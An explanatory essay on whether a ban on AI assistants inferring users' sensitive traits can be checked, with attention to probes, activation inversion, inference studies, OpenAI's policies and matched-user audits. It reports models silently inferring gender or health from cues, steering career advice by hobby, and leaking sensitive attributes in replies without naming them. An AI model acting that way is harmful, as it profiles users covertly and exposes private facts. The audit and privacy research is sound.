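# Whether a ban on AI models inferring sensitive facts about their users can be verified

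## What a ban on inferring user attributes could mean

A ban on inferring user attributes forbids an AI system to work out certain facts about the person using it. Most of these are attributes that privacy and discrimination law already protects, such as race, religion, health, sexual orientation or gender. The ban covers conclusions the system draws from what users write, but not facts they disclose about themselves. Developers of AI assistants have written roughly similar rules into their policies, and some legislatures have passed related statutes. Whether anyone can check that an assistant follows such a rule depends on what "infer" means for a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece.

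Suppose an assistant has stored the note "plays netball" about a user. Weeks later the user, who is about to leave school and likes biology, asks for career advice. The operator forbids the assistant from inferring gender, and the user has never mentioned theirs.

Far more women than men play netball, so the note suggests the user is a woman without saying so. Anything in a conversation that works this way is a cue. A first name, a hobby or a turn of phrase can be one. If, to use invented figures, 1 woman in 20 and 1 man in 400 play netball, the note is twenty times more likely for a woman than for a man. Someone who started with even odds would move to 20 to 1 after reading it, a probability of about 95%. Simple arithmetic is enough to infer the forbidden fact from a permitted one, so this ban is harder to define than, say, a ban on asking users for their medical records.

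### From conversation to activations to words

Software first joins the operator's instructions, the stored notes and the user's question into one text, then cuts that text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and recalculates that list at each of a series of layers, mixing in numbers from the tokens before it. The numbers at each layer are called the model's activations. Partway through the layers, the activations for the word "career" may carry traces of "biology" and "netball". The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

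If the model estimates the user's gender, the estimate is a pattern spread over many activations, not a value in a slot labeled "gender", and a person reading the answer may see no sign of it. A latent inference is an estimate that the model forms from cues but does not put into words. Latent inferences are useful for prediction, because information about a writer helps a model predict what the writer will say next, and there is good evidence that capable models form them.

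Researchers look for such patterns with a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from activations. They train it on activations from many conversations with people whose gender they know. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. If the probe predicts gender well on conversations outside its training data, the activations contain information about gender. But this doesn't show whether the model had already formed an estimate of the user's gender or the probe computed one from traces of the word "netball".

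Some inferences are written out in text that the user cannot see, so they are hidden but not latent. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, describes hidden "chain-of-thought" messages, in which a model reasons in text before it answers and which users see at most in summary (OpenAI, 2025). If that text includes the words "user is probably female", the model has stated the inference where the user cannot see it. The same is true of a new line in the stored notes.

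### Four claims a ban could make

An operator that says its assistant "does not infer gender" might mean any of four things, ranging from a modest claim about words to a very strong claim about information.

| Claim | What it means for the netball player | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | The assistant never writes that the user is, or probably is, a woman | The text the model produces, including notes and hidden reasoning |
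| Not used | The career advice is what it would have been without any estimate of the user's gender | Comparisons of answers, and interventions: deliberate changes to the activations during a run, to see whether the answer changes |
| Not represented | No estimate of gender forms in the activations when the model reads the note | Access to the activations, and a way to tell an estimate from the raw material for one |
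| Not recoverable | Nobody could work out the user's gender from anything the system holds | A guarantee that covers every method of prediction, applied to the stored text as well as the model |

Each claim in the table implies the ones above it. A model that never forms an estimate has none to use, and a model whose estimate never changes an answer cannot state that estimate in one. The reverse does not hold, so showing that a model never states an estimate leaves the other three claims open. Violating one claim also violates every claim below it, so an assistant that writes "as a young woman in science" based on the note has violated all four.

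"Not stated" is the easiest meaning to check, because most of it needs only black-box access, where an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs without examining the model's internals. If an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen answers and finds no breach, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 (the upper limit, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the sample size). Hints are harder to judge. An answer that recommends scholarships for women in engineering asserts nothing about the user, but it makes little sense unless the model has guessed that the user is a woman.

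Tests by Plan International, a children's rights organisation, show fairly clearly how an assistant might use gender. The organisation asked ChatGPT the same questions under different user profiles. Dagens PS's *AI:s råd till unga kvinnor* reports that ChatGPT more often suggested work such as nursing or childcare to girls, and becoming a doctor, paramedic or firefighter to boys. It also encouraged boys more often to ask for high pay. The profiles stated the user's gender, so the tests show what a model may do with that information, but not that it would guess gender from a sport. Still, a netball player who likes biology could get the nursing suggestion without the word "woman" appearing anywhere.

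The natural check is a matched-user test, which changes "netball" to another sport in the note and compares the advice. But netball is also a legitimate fact about the user, so a suggestion to look into netball coaching would change with the sport even if gender played no role. An auditor who finds a difference still has to show that the model's estimate of gender caused it, which requires white-box access, the ability to inspect and alter what happens inside the model.

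Inoffensive output is weak evidence about what a model represents internally. *Do language models have an issue with gender?* (Hafner, 2025) describes experiments in which Hafner and her co-authors found that all 16 language models they tested, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, had learned a binary concept of gender, which was more ingrained in larger models. Hafner argues that developers can train a model not to voice stereotypes while its internal representations still rest on them. The study concerns what models associate with gender in general and does not measure their estimates about a particular user. It still gives a reason to doubt that a model has not represented a user's gender just because its output is inoffensive.

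The claim that an attribute is "not recoverable" is false for the netball player even before the model runs. On the invented figures, an auditor could use the stored note to guess the player's gender by hand with 95% confidence. How well the wording of a conversation alone predicts an attribute is called the text baseline, and a probe that does no better than this baseline shows very little. To make the claim true, the operator would have to delete the note and every other cue the user has left, so the assistant would also lose the information about netball.

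### The rules developers have written

In August 2024, OpenAI published a rule about GPT-4o inferring facts from a person's voice, along with a test of the rule. GPT-4o processed speech directly, including accents and intonation that a transcript would have dropped. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's risks and the tests for them, defines two categories. "Ungrounded inference" means inferring something about a speaker that nobody could determine from the audio alone. OpenAI's list includes race, occupation, religious beliefs, intelligence, gender identity, sexual preference and criminal history. "Sensitive trait attribution" means inferring something that the audio could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality.

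OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests of the first kind, such as a question about how intelligent a speaker is, and to hedge its answers to the second. If a user asks about a speaker's accent, for example, the model may reply that the speaker sounds British, based on the audio. On OpenAI's own test, an early version behaved correctly 60% of the time and the deployed version 84%.

That is a real improvement, but on a narrow question. OpenAI generally converted written prompts to speech, played them to the model and scored only the text of its replies. The result therefore bears only on the "not stated" meaning of a ban, and only for requests that ask for the trait. A model that took a speaker for a woman from her voice and steered her towards nursing could have got a perfect score. The 84% figure also doesn't separate two kinds of error, forbidden guesses and needless refusals to discuss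 an accent. OpenAI did separate the figures for identifying a speaker by voice, where the model was correct 98% of the time when it should refuse and 83% of the time when it should comply.

The same report describes a test that comes closer to measuring whether the model uses what it infers about a speaker. OpenAI gave the model identical tasks in different voices, including 27 English voice samples from speakers of many countries and both genders. The model did slightly worse on the diverse voices than on OpenAI's own system voices, but the difference was not significant. However, the capability tasks were trivia, multiple-choice questions and text completion, which have right answers. An estimate of the user's gender could affect career advice far more, because there is no single right answer.

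OpenAI's current rules mostly concern how a model uses sensitive facts about users, rather than whether it infers them. The October 2025 Model Spec, since superseded, barred the assistant from showing preference based on protected traits unless law or context required it. Its example is a proof of the Pythagorean theorem that earns 5 out of 5 under the name Mike and must earn the same mark under the name Maria. The name is a cue to protected traits, and the example doesn't forbid the model from noticing it, only from giving Maria a lower mark.

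On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published the current edition of the Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes its section "Consider context carefully" as covering how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. The model is thus instructed to draw conclusions about the user, within limits. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026), it should use memory proportionately and respect the user's privacy and control. In an example close to the netball case, a user compares job offers, and the model may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it makes those assumptions visible and open to correction. This would allow advice that openly takes training evenings into account, but not advice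 that suggests nursing because the model silently inferred the user's gender from netball.

Other examples in the new edition concern disclosure and slant. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports one in which a user who has confided a pregnancy asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants, and the model should mention only dietary restrictions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces two more, including one in which a user who once called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model must not quietly tilt its summary to suit the user. Since the user had already stated their affiliation, the model had nothing to infer, and the rule can only be about how it uses that information.

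In the other case, the user asks for pad Thai, and an old order confirmation in the available context mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI marks it as bad to place the order without regard to the allergy, or to tell the restaurant about it without telling the user. In the good answer, the model tells the user what it noticed and asks whether to add a note. So OpenAI wants the model to notice and mention at least this one health fact. If an operator had promised that its assistant never brings up a user's health unprompted, OpenAI's preferred answer would break that promise.

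None of this is a promise about activations, and the Model Spec would be an odd place for one. OpenAI describes it as "an interface, not an implementation" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It covers the model but not the whole product, which includes memory as a separate feature. It is also partly a target, since OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

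The nearest thing to a rule on forming an inference is in OpenAI's privacy policy. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, first captured the policy in March 2026 and quotes a line in which the company states that it does not process sensitive personal data "for the purposes of inferring characteristics about a consumer". This covers more than how an inference is used, since the processing itself would be the violation. But it has two limits. The input data must be sensitive, and a note about netball hardly is. The inference must also be the purpose of the processing, while a language model that estimates gender in the course of suggesting a career does so as a by-product. On a plain reading, a model could guess the netball player's gender every day without breaching the policy.

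### Whether the inference itself is worth banning

Most of these rules cover only conduct, so a ban on the inference itself needs a further justification. One is that profiling wrongs people regardless of its consequences. The user mentioned netball, and the assistant recorded an inference about their gender without being asked. The user cannot see that record, and if he is one of the men who play netball, it is false and he has no occasion to correct it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) says of personalised systems in general that people have little visibility into how the systems represent them and limited ability to change it. It adds that people tell chatbots things they would never type into a search box, including health issues and career doubts, so chatbots have unusually many cues to draw on.

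The best-known legal statement of this concern is *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt. They argue that European data protection law protects the data people hand over much better than the conclusions companies draw from it. Their remedy is narrower than a ban. For high-risk inferences, a company would have to justify in advance why the data is an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant to the decision and whether the method is reliable, and the person could challenge the result afterwards. The proposal is aimed at important decisions, such as those on loans or jobs. It gives good grounds for objecting to a stored profile that someone will act on, but weaker grounds for objecting to a pattern of activations that lasts only while a model writes a paragraph.

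Leakage is the more practical worry. Tech Policy Press' *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* points out that assistants offer no reliable way to stop a medical disclosure in one conversation from carrying over into a work email, where it might reveal a disability to an employer. A model's guess about a user could leak in the same way, and might also be wrong. But the information that leaks in this example was stored by the system. Operators have little reason to keep activations long after an answer is finished, and the model can rebuild its estimate whenever it rereads the stored note. The risk of leakage therefore supports strict rules about what goes into memory, but is a weaker reason to restrict what happens during a single run.

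A ban on forming the estimate has a third advantage, probably the best one. If the estimate never forms, it can't affect an answer in ways no tester thought to look for, such as a slightly lower salary figure, a warmer tone, or an option missing from a list. An operator who could ensure that the attribute was "not represented" would mostly no longer have to keep policing how the model uses it.

An opposing view is that only conduct harms people. A careers adviser who meets the netball player in person will form an impression of their gender within a second, and nobody proposes to forbid that. People judge the adviser by the advice. On this view, a latent inference that is never recorded and doesn't affect what the model does harms no one, and enforcing a rule against it takes effort that should go into addressing the nursing suggestion.

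Its defenders can add that an assistant needs some idea of who the user is to give helpful answers. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized* (2025) describes the benefit of personalization as more relevant responses without the user having to specify every detail. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models must understand human intentions to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. In French, many adjectives and job titles change with the gender of the person addressed, so an assistant writing to the netball player has to pick a form, use both or avoid gendered words. OpenAI also applies extra safeguards to users under 18, and extending them to a teenager who has not given an age requires estimating it.

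This argument is strong for intentions and preferences, and for attributes that bear directly on safety. It is much weaker for gender in career advice, where the assistant could ask about gender or leave it out. One of Plan International's results falls between these cases. In some answers about health and appearance, ChatGPT warned girls but not boys about the risk of eating disorders. Some readers will see this as a sensible adjustment to the person asking, and others as a stereotype that leaves boys with an eating disorder unwarned. They would disagree in the same way if the model had guessed the gender from a note about netball.

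## Why capable models infer user attributes without being asked

Under a ban on inference, a model may read the note "plays netball" but must not work out anything about the user's gender from it. This is difficult because the note itself carries information about gender, whoever reads it. A reader who thinks the user is equally likely to be a man or a woman has 1 bit of uncertainty, the amount removed by answering a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. On the invented figures used earlier, the note moves the odds to 20 to 1 and leaves about 0.28 bits. The average reduction in uncertainty over everything users might write is the mutual information between the attribute A and the message X, written I(A;X).

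A model with fixed weights computes its activations, H, only from the text it receives, X, which includes any stored notes. The activations therefore cannot contain more information about a user attribute, A, such as gender, than the text does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, which gives I(A;H) ≤ I(A;X).

That is only an upper limit, but a model reaches it if two different messages never produce the same activations, because the activations then identify the message, including its cues (*Conditional probing*, 2021). *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this condition holds with probability one for standard language models that start from random weights and go through ordinary training. The paper also reports finding no counterexamples in real models, after about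 5 billion pairwise comparisons among 100,000 prompts.

The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt's text from the model's activations. Activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so the algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the observed activations, then moves on to the second. On GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model, it recovered every 20-token test prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

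SIPIT needs the activations at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient method that uses only the last position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also describes the information as present but computationally hard to recover. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes. Rounding could in theory give two messages the same activations, though the search for counterexamples used rounded numbers too.

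The "not recoverable" claim therefore cannot hold for a model that reads the message. If the model can suggest netball coaching, it has retained the word "netball", and anyone who recovers that word can use the 20-to-1 odds to infer the attribute.

This does not show that the model itself has applied them. The inequality describes an ideal reader, whereas a person who has never heard of netball learns nothing about the writer's gender from the note. A model can turn a faint pattern in the wording into one that its later layers can easily use, but whether it does so for gender depends on what training rewards.

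### Why training rewards an estimate

Developers train a language model to predict the next token of existing text, adjusting its weights to reduce its loss. The loss on each token is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 2 bits when p is 1/4.

Suppose a text contains two cues to its author's gender: a turn of phrase that women use four times as often as men, and a hobby that is three times as common among women. If the cues are independent within each group, their likelihood ratios multiply. Starting from even odds, they give 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. (Two cues that reflect the same fact, such as playing netball and owning netball shoes, would count for less.)

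Suppose women would write a certain word next with probability 0.8 and men with probability 0.2. A model that ignores the cues can do no better than predict 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 1 bit. A model that uses the 12/13 estimate that the author is a woman predicts the word with probability 12/13 × 0.8 + 1/13 × 0.2, or about 0.75, and its expected loss is about 0.8 bits. Certainty about the author's gender would reduce the loss to 0.72 bits, so two modest cues provide about 70% of the possible gain.

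Saving a fifth of a bit on one word is a small gain, but such savings add up because training covers an enormous number of texts by authors whose characteristics affect what they write. The savings count even if nobody labels the authors. In 2024 the essay *Language Models Model Us* argued that models' skill at guessing who wrote a text is not very surprising, because predicting a text token by token takes a good understanding of its often unknown author.

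### Whether a model needs the estimate

This argument has a gap, because training rewards the prediction of 0.75 whether or not the model estimates gender to reach it. A model could learn to predict the word directly from the phrase and the hobby and have the same loss. The "not represented" claim would then be true of that model, even though its answers would still differ between men and women.

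Linking cues to words only directly would be inefficient, which is a reason to doubt that models do it. If 1,000 cues bear on gender and gender affects 1,000 words, linking every cue to every word takes a million connections, while linking them through one intermediate value for gender takes 2,000. The intermediate value also lets the model handle combinations of cues that never occurred together in training. However, it only helps where cues affect words through gender. "Netball" makes "court" more likely for reasons unrelated to gender, so a model probably has both kinds of links, and it takes experiments to find out how much each kind contributes to its predictions.

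In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) ran such experiments on four open models: Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and the much smaller OLMo2-1B. They wrote 2,500 synthetic prompts in which users state whether they are male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor. Each prompt also mentions someone with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbor, so a probe has to separate the user from other people in the text. The probes did this with an AUC of at least 0.99 for the three larger models and 0.92 for OLMo. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

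That alone is unremarkable, since the prompts contain the answer. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then applied the same probes to prompts in which the user gave only a name, a job or a preference. On Magistral, the gender probe separated common male and female first names with an AUC of 0.989, and the race probe did nearly as well on surnames. For 50 occupations, the researchers compared the probes' scores with American labor statistics:

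| Model | Rank correlation of gender score with share of women in the job | Rank correlation of class score with hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

A probe trained on "I'm a woman" also responds to "nurse", which suggests that both feed a common pattern in the models, roughly what an estimate of the user's gender would look like. If the models only went straight from "nurse" to the words that tend to follow it, the probe would have no obvious reason to respond. But "nurse" appears near feminine words in ordinary text whoever the nurse is, so the probe might be responding to that association rather than to a guess about this user. Including other people in the training prompts makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, and probe scores also have more general problems.

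The models can also use the pattern. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti shifted the activations along the gender direction, the models' guess at the user's first name changed between Luna and Max. The strength of the associations appears to come from the training text. In a sample of OLMo's public training data, the share of women among people doing a job correlated at 0.80 with the model's gender score for that job, and the correlation for sports was similar.

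In a further experiment, much like the netball case, the researchers put a sport into the system prompt as if it were a stored memory, then had the model choose between a stereotypically male occupation and a stereotypically female one. OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the male-stereotyped job in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men and 62.5% when it was associated with women. Yet it refused more than 98% of requests for the same advice "as a man" or "as a woman". A test that only stated the user's gender would have produced almost only refusals and missed the 20-point gap.

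The gap doesn't show that GPT-5 estimated gender, though. GPT-5's activations are not public, so the probes ran on the open models, and a sport can be directly relevant to a career, as netball is to coaching. The prompt also told the model to answer with one of the two jobs, while a real careers conversation would allow questions.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also acknowledge that their prompts are synthetic and may not match how people really write, that their categories are binary, and that the names, jobs and survey items reflect American culture. They describe the links from training data to representations to behavior as correlations, and leave the question of whether they are causal to later work.

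Later work has partly linked the internal pattern to the advice. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared conversations containing a demographic cue with neutral versions in five models. A localized signal in the activations correlated with how much the recommendations changed, at up to 0.87, and removing the signal could suppress the cue's influence. Signals from several cues largely combined, much as likelihood ratios do, although their effects on the output did not simply add up. These results are hard to reconcile with a purely direct route from cue to advice, at least in the models and settings where the correlation was that high.

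### How much models can work out from text

The cues are plentiful, and older methods could use them without a large language model. *PANDORA Talks* (2020), a study of Reddit users, reports that a gender classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was right for 89.3% of 3,084 users.

Language models have reduced the effort needed to infer personal attributes from text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine models, including GPT-4, could infer eight attributes, such as location, income and sex, from comments from 520 Reddit profiles. The best accuracy was about 85% for the first guess and 95% for the top three. GPT-4 correctly named Melbourne from a comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a maneuver drivers make there. The models needed about a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that human labelers did. But those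 labelers had supplied the correct answers, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers. The comments also came from forums chosen because people reveal personal details there.

Newer work with simple tools supports more cautious conclusions about single comments. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, converted over a million Reddit comments into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize a text, and trained basic classifiers on them. Compared with always guessing the most common group, the classifiers raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by an average of 0.25 for gender, 0.24 for being under 25, and between 0.20 and 0.23 for four personality traits. These averages are inflated because a preliminary search had already picked out the most promising pairs of forum and trait, and some comments stated the attribute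 outright ("I'm a single male"). Agarwalla and Sayer suggest that larger models may make such inferences too, but their experiment shows only that a classifier trained with labels can find the cues.

The best measurement for conversations with an AI assistant comes from Zaman and Garimella (2026), *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which users described their own demographics, and had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, guess those demographics from the remaining messages.

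| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Conventional classifier | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The scores are F1 weighted by group size. Country was the easiest attribute to infer, partly because Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, and the language model barely beat the conventional classifier on age. The errors matter more for a ban, because a wrong estimate can affect an answer as easily as a right one. The model classified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they asked about programming or finance, and placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. An auditor who counts only correct guesses will therefore miss many of the inferences that affect users.

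Llama-3.3-70B is well behind the best current models. The evidence on those models comes from a related task, identifying who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, without web access or a list of candidates, named the writer of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from 2020 that had never been public. The model also found the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Naming someone usually reveals much else about them. However, the skill depends on how much of the person's writing the model has probably seen in training. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the writer of none of the 91 stories by unknown authors, and the typical user of a careers assistant is much more like those authors.

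All of these studies asked the model to guess, so they measure whether it can infer attributes, not whether it does so unprompted. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing unprompted inference. It gave current assistants a routine task, such as replying to a hotel, and a memory containing records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, Judaism or financial distress. The task did not require those records. A second model then guessed the attribute from only the request and the reply.

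Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol revealed the attribute without naming it. In 21% of cases, after subtracting a control without the records, the second model's first guess was correct for at least one of five replies. The figure was 14.6% for Sonnet 5.5 and 13% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and none of the three named the attribute in more than 1% of cases. The assistants requested low-sodium food, for instance, or a refrigerator for medication. They drew practical conclusions about health that nobody had requested, though from records that revealed much more than a note about a sport.

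### What blocking the inference would cost

Two older lines of argument, one from law and one from mathematics, hold that a system cannot shed such inferences and stay equally useful.

The first argument comes from *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, which concerns automated decisions such as hiring. They argue that deleting a protected attribute from the data achieves little because other fields also encode it. Those fields are often relevant to the decision, so removing them makes the decisions less accurate. The netball note is one such field.

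Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz went further in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They argue that if a protected attribute helps predict an outcome and the permitted data don't directly capture the reason, a system trained to predict that outcome will find stand-ins for the attribute. If the obvious stand-ins are removed, it will find less obvious ones. In the worked example above, training pushes the system to recover the fifth of a bit in this way.

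Gender may predict which careers people choose, but mostly through interests, priorities and circumstances, which an assistant can ask about instead. Once a netball player seeking career advice has said that they like biology and want predictable hours, an estimate of their gender adds less, so blocking it does less harm to the advice. For a medical question where sex affects the right dose, there may be no such substitute.

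The mathematical argument began with the statistician Tore Dalenius, who proposed in 1977 that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this goal. Suppose a woman's height is secret, and someone knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database gives them that average, they can work out her height, even if the database holds nothing about her.

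The general proof constructs a remark of this kind for any database from which people can learn something new. The remark is the secret encrypted with the database's answer as the key, so an adversary who has the remark still needs the database to read the secret.

In the netball case, the model's general knowledge corresponds to the database and the user's note to the remark. The comparison is limited because Dwork's theorem concerns what some adversary could learn in the worst case, not what a model will compute in a typical one. The theorem weakens the claim that an attribute is "not recoverable" but doesn't settle whether it is "not represented". Her replacement standard, differential privacy, requires only that results stay nearly the same whether or not any one person's data is included. A model trained to that standard would still associate netball with women, since no single player's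 data creates the association.

### How far "near-inevitable" holds

It is fair to call the ability to infer user attributes nearly inevitable. A model that predicts human writing well will be able to make many such inferences, and nothing in the evidence suggests that more capable models lose this ability.

Not every conversation gives a model enough to infer a user's attributes. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula may contain no usable cue, leaving the model with only base rates. Models may still guess. *DAIQ* (2025) found that 18 models frequently attributed demographics to people asking neutral questions, usually those of the socially dominant group, and that prompting the models to abstain markedly reduced this. Longer histories supply more cues. Among the users whose gender Zaman and Garimella's model eventually got right and kept right, half needed no more than the first 5% of their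 messages. Users averaged roughly a thousand messages, however, so 5% can still mean dozens. Single conversations are harder, and *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examines them by having a model guess seven attributes from real ones.

Attributes differ at least as much in how well models can infer them. In the 2024 experiments behind *Language Models Model Us*, GPT-3.5 correctly identified people's gender from their dating-profile essays 86% of the time. It was right about sexual orientation 67% of the time, whereas always answering "straight" would have scored 93%. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) compared three models' guesses with 555 interviewees' own questionnaire answers and concluded that the models' ability was limited. In Zaman and Garimella's study, income and voting preference were also hard to infer from Indian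 users' ChatGPT histories. A single rule on gender, religion, health and sexual orientation therefore covers some attributes that a model may estimate within a few messages and others that it may never estimate better than chance.

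## Comparing answers given to matched users

If a model can infer gender from a hobby, the inference may or may not affect its advice. A matched-user test checks for such an effect and needs only black-box access, so a regulator or journalist can run it without the operator's help.

### Running the test

For the netball player, the auditor picks an attribute, such as gender, and something to count, such as whether the answer suggests a caring job like nursing. The auditor then writes pairs of conversations that ask the same question about careers and mention biology, but the stored note is "plays netball" in one version and "plays rugby" in the other. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the same user could get nursing in one answer and physiotherapy in the next, so the auditor has to run each version many times. A person or a second model marks whether each answer suggests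 a caring job, and the auditor compares the rates for the two versions.

How the answers are scored can distort the result. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used GPT-4o to judge whether pairs of ChatGPT answers fitted a harmful stereotype. When the prompt included which group had received each answer, GPT-4o flagged nearly any difference as a stereotype, and often flagged the same pair again with the labels swapped. Hiding the labels and having GPT-4o match the answers to the groups reduced the problem. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a related fault in a reward model, a program trained on human preferences to score answers. It gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male user. The scorer should therefore not see the group labels or any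 cues to the user's group in the prompt.

The auditor also needs to know how much answers vary anyway. Repeating one prompt isn't enough to measure this, because any change of wording can change an answer. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, changed its answer in 14.9% of 919 medical exam cases when the patient's gender was swapped, and in 14.1% when one sentence was reworded without changing the gender. In a further experiment with two Llama models, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 the change was indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase that altered about as many tokens. These cases describe a patient rather than the user, but the same precaution applies. An auditor should reword "plays netball" as "is a netball player" and measure how much that alone changes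 the advice.

Using paraphrases as a baseline can also hide a real bias. Rewording a prompt can change as many answers as changing the person's group, even when only the group change shifts answers consistently in one direction. Yang and colleagues therefore measured direction as well. They gave Qwen3-32B biographies of professors and nurses and asked for the person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female cut the odds of "professor" by about 40%. The final answer flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than it did after a paraphrase, because the model usually favored one answer too strongly for the shift to change it. Measuring the shift required the model's probabilities for the next token, which some commercial services don't provide.

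### Why swapping a cue is not swapping the attribute

An ideal matched-user test would check a condition that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues defined in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). For a person with attribute A = a and other observed features X = x, it requires

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. Ŷ is the system's output, and U stands for unobserved background factors that the attribute does not cause. The arrow means setting A to a value and letting the consequences follow. In words, each answer would be just as likely for this person if they had belonged to another group and everything that group membership does not cause had stayed the same.

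An auditor who compares matched users cannot account for everything else about a user that would have been different if the sensitive fact had been different. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that sets prices by the color of the car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The insurer never looks at race but charges that group more. The pricing fails the condition that a driver's price must stay the same if their race, and whatever follows from it, had been different, because a driver from that group would have been less likely to own a red car and might have been charged a different price.

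Likewise, if the netball player is a girl, a version of her born a boy would probably have taken up another sport, and his first name and some of his phrasing might be different too. Nobody can produce the conversation that boy would have had. Replacing netball with another sport in the text changes a fact about the user but leaves their gender and all other traces of it unchanged. Changing the first name alters more than intended, because names are also clues to age, class and ethnicity.

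Taken literally, the condition is also stricter than the "not used" claim. An assistant that suggests netball coaching to the girl, and would have suggested football coaching to the boy, fails the condition even if it never estimated anyone's gender. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that allow effects along chosen causal paths, which would let an auditor exempt the coaching suggestion.

Demir and colleagues restate the condition for written answers. Two prompts, x and x′, differ only in the wording that signals the group, and they must satisfy p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′) for every h. H(Y) stands for the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone of the answer Y. No general formula for H exists, so a scorer has to be used instead. One alternative, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), is to convert the answers to embeddings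 and test whether their whole distribution has shifted.

Demir and colleagues also labeled each of their roughly 2,500 prompt pairs by whether the group should affect a correct answer. An auditor needs similar labels, because a test that always required equal answers would penalize a model for recommending different doses to men and women when the correct dose depends on sex.

### How many answers a pass requires

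The earlier limit of 1 outright violation per 1,000 answers follows from observing 3,000 answers without one, because a model with that violation rate would have only a 5% chance, (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰, of producing none. A model within this limit could still produce 1,000 violations per million conversations. Lowering the limit to one per million would take about 3 million trials without a violation.

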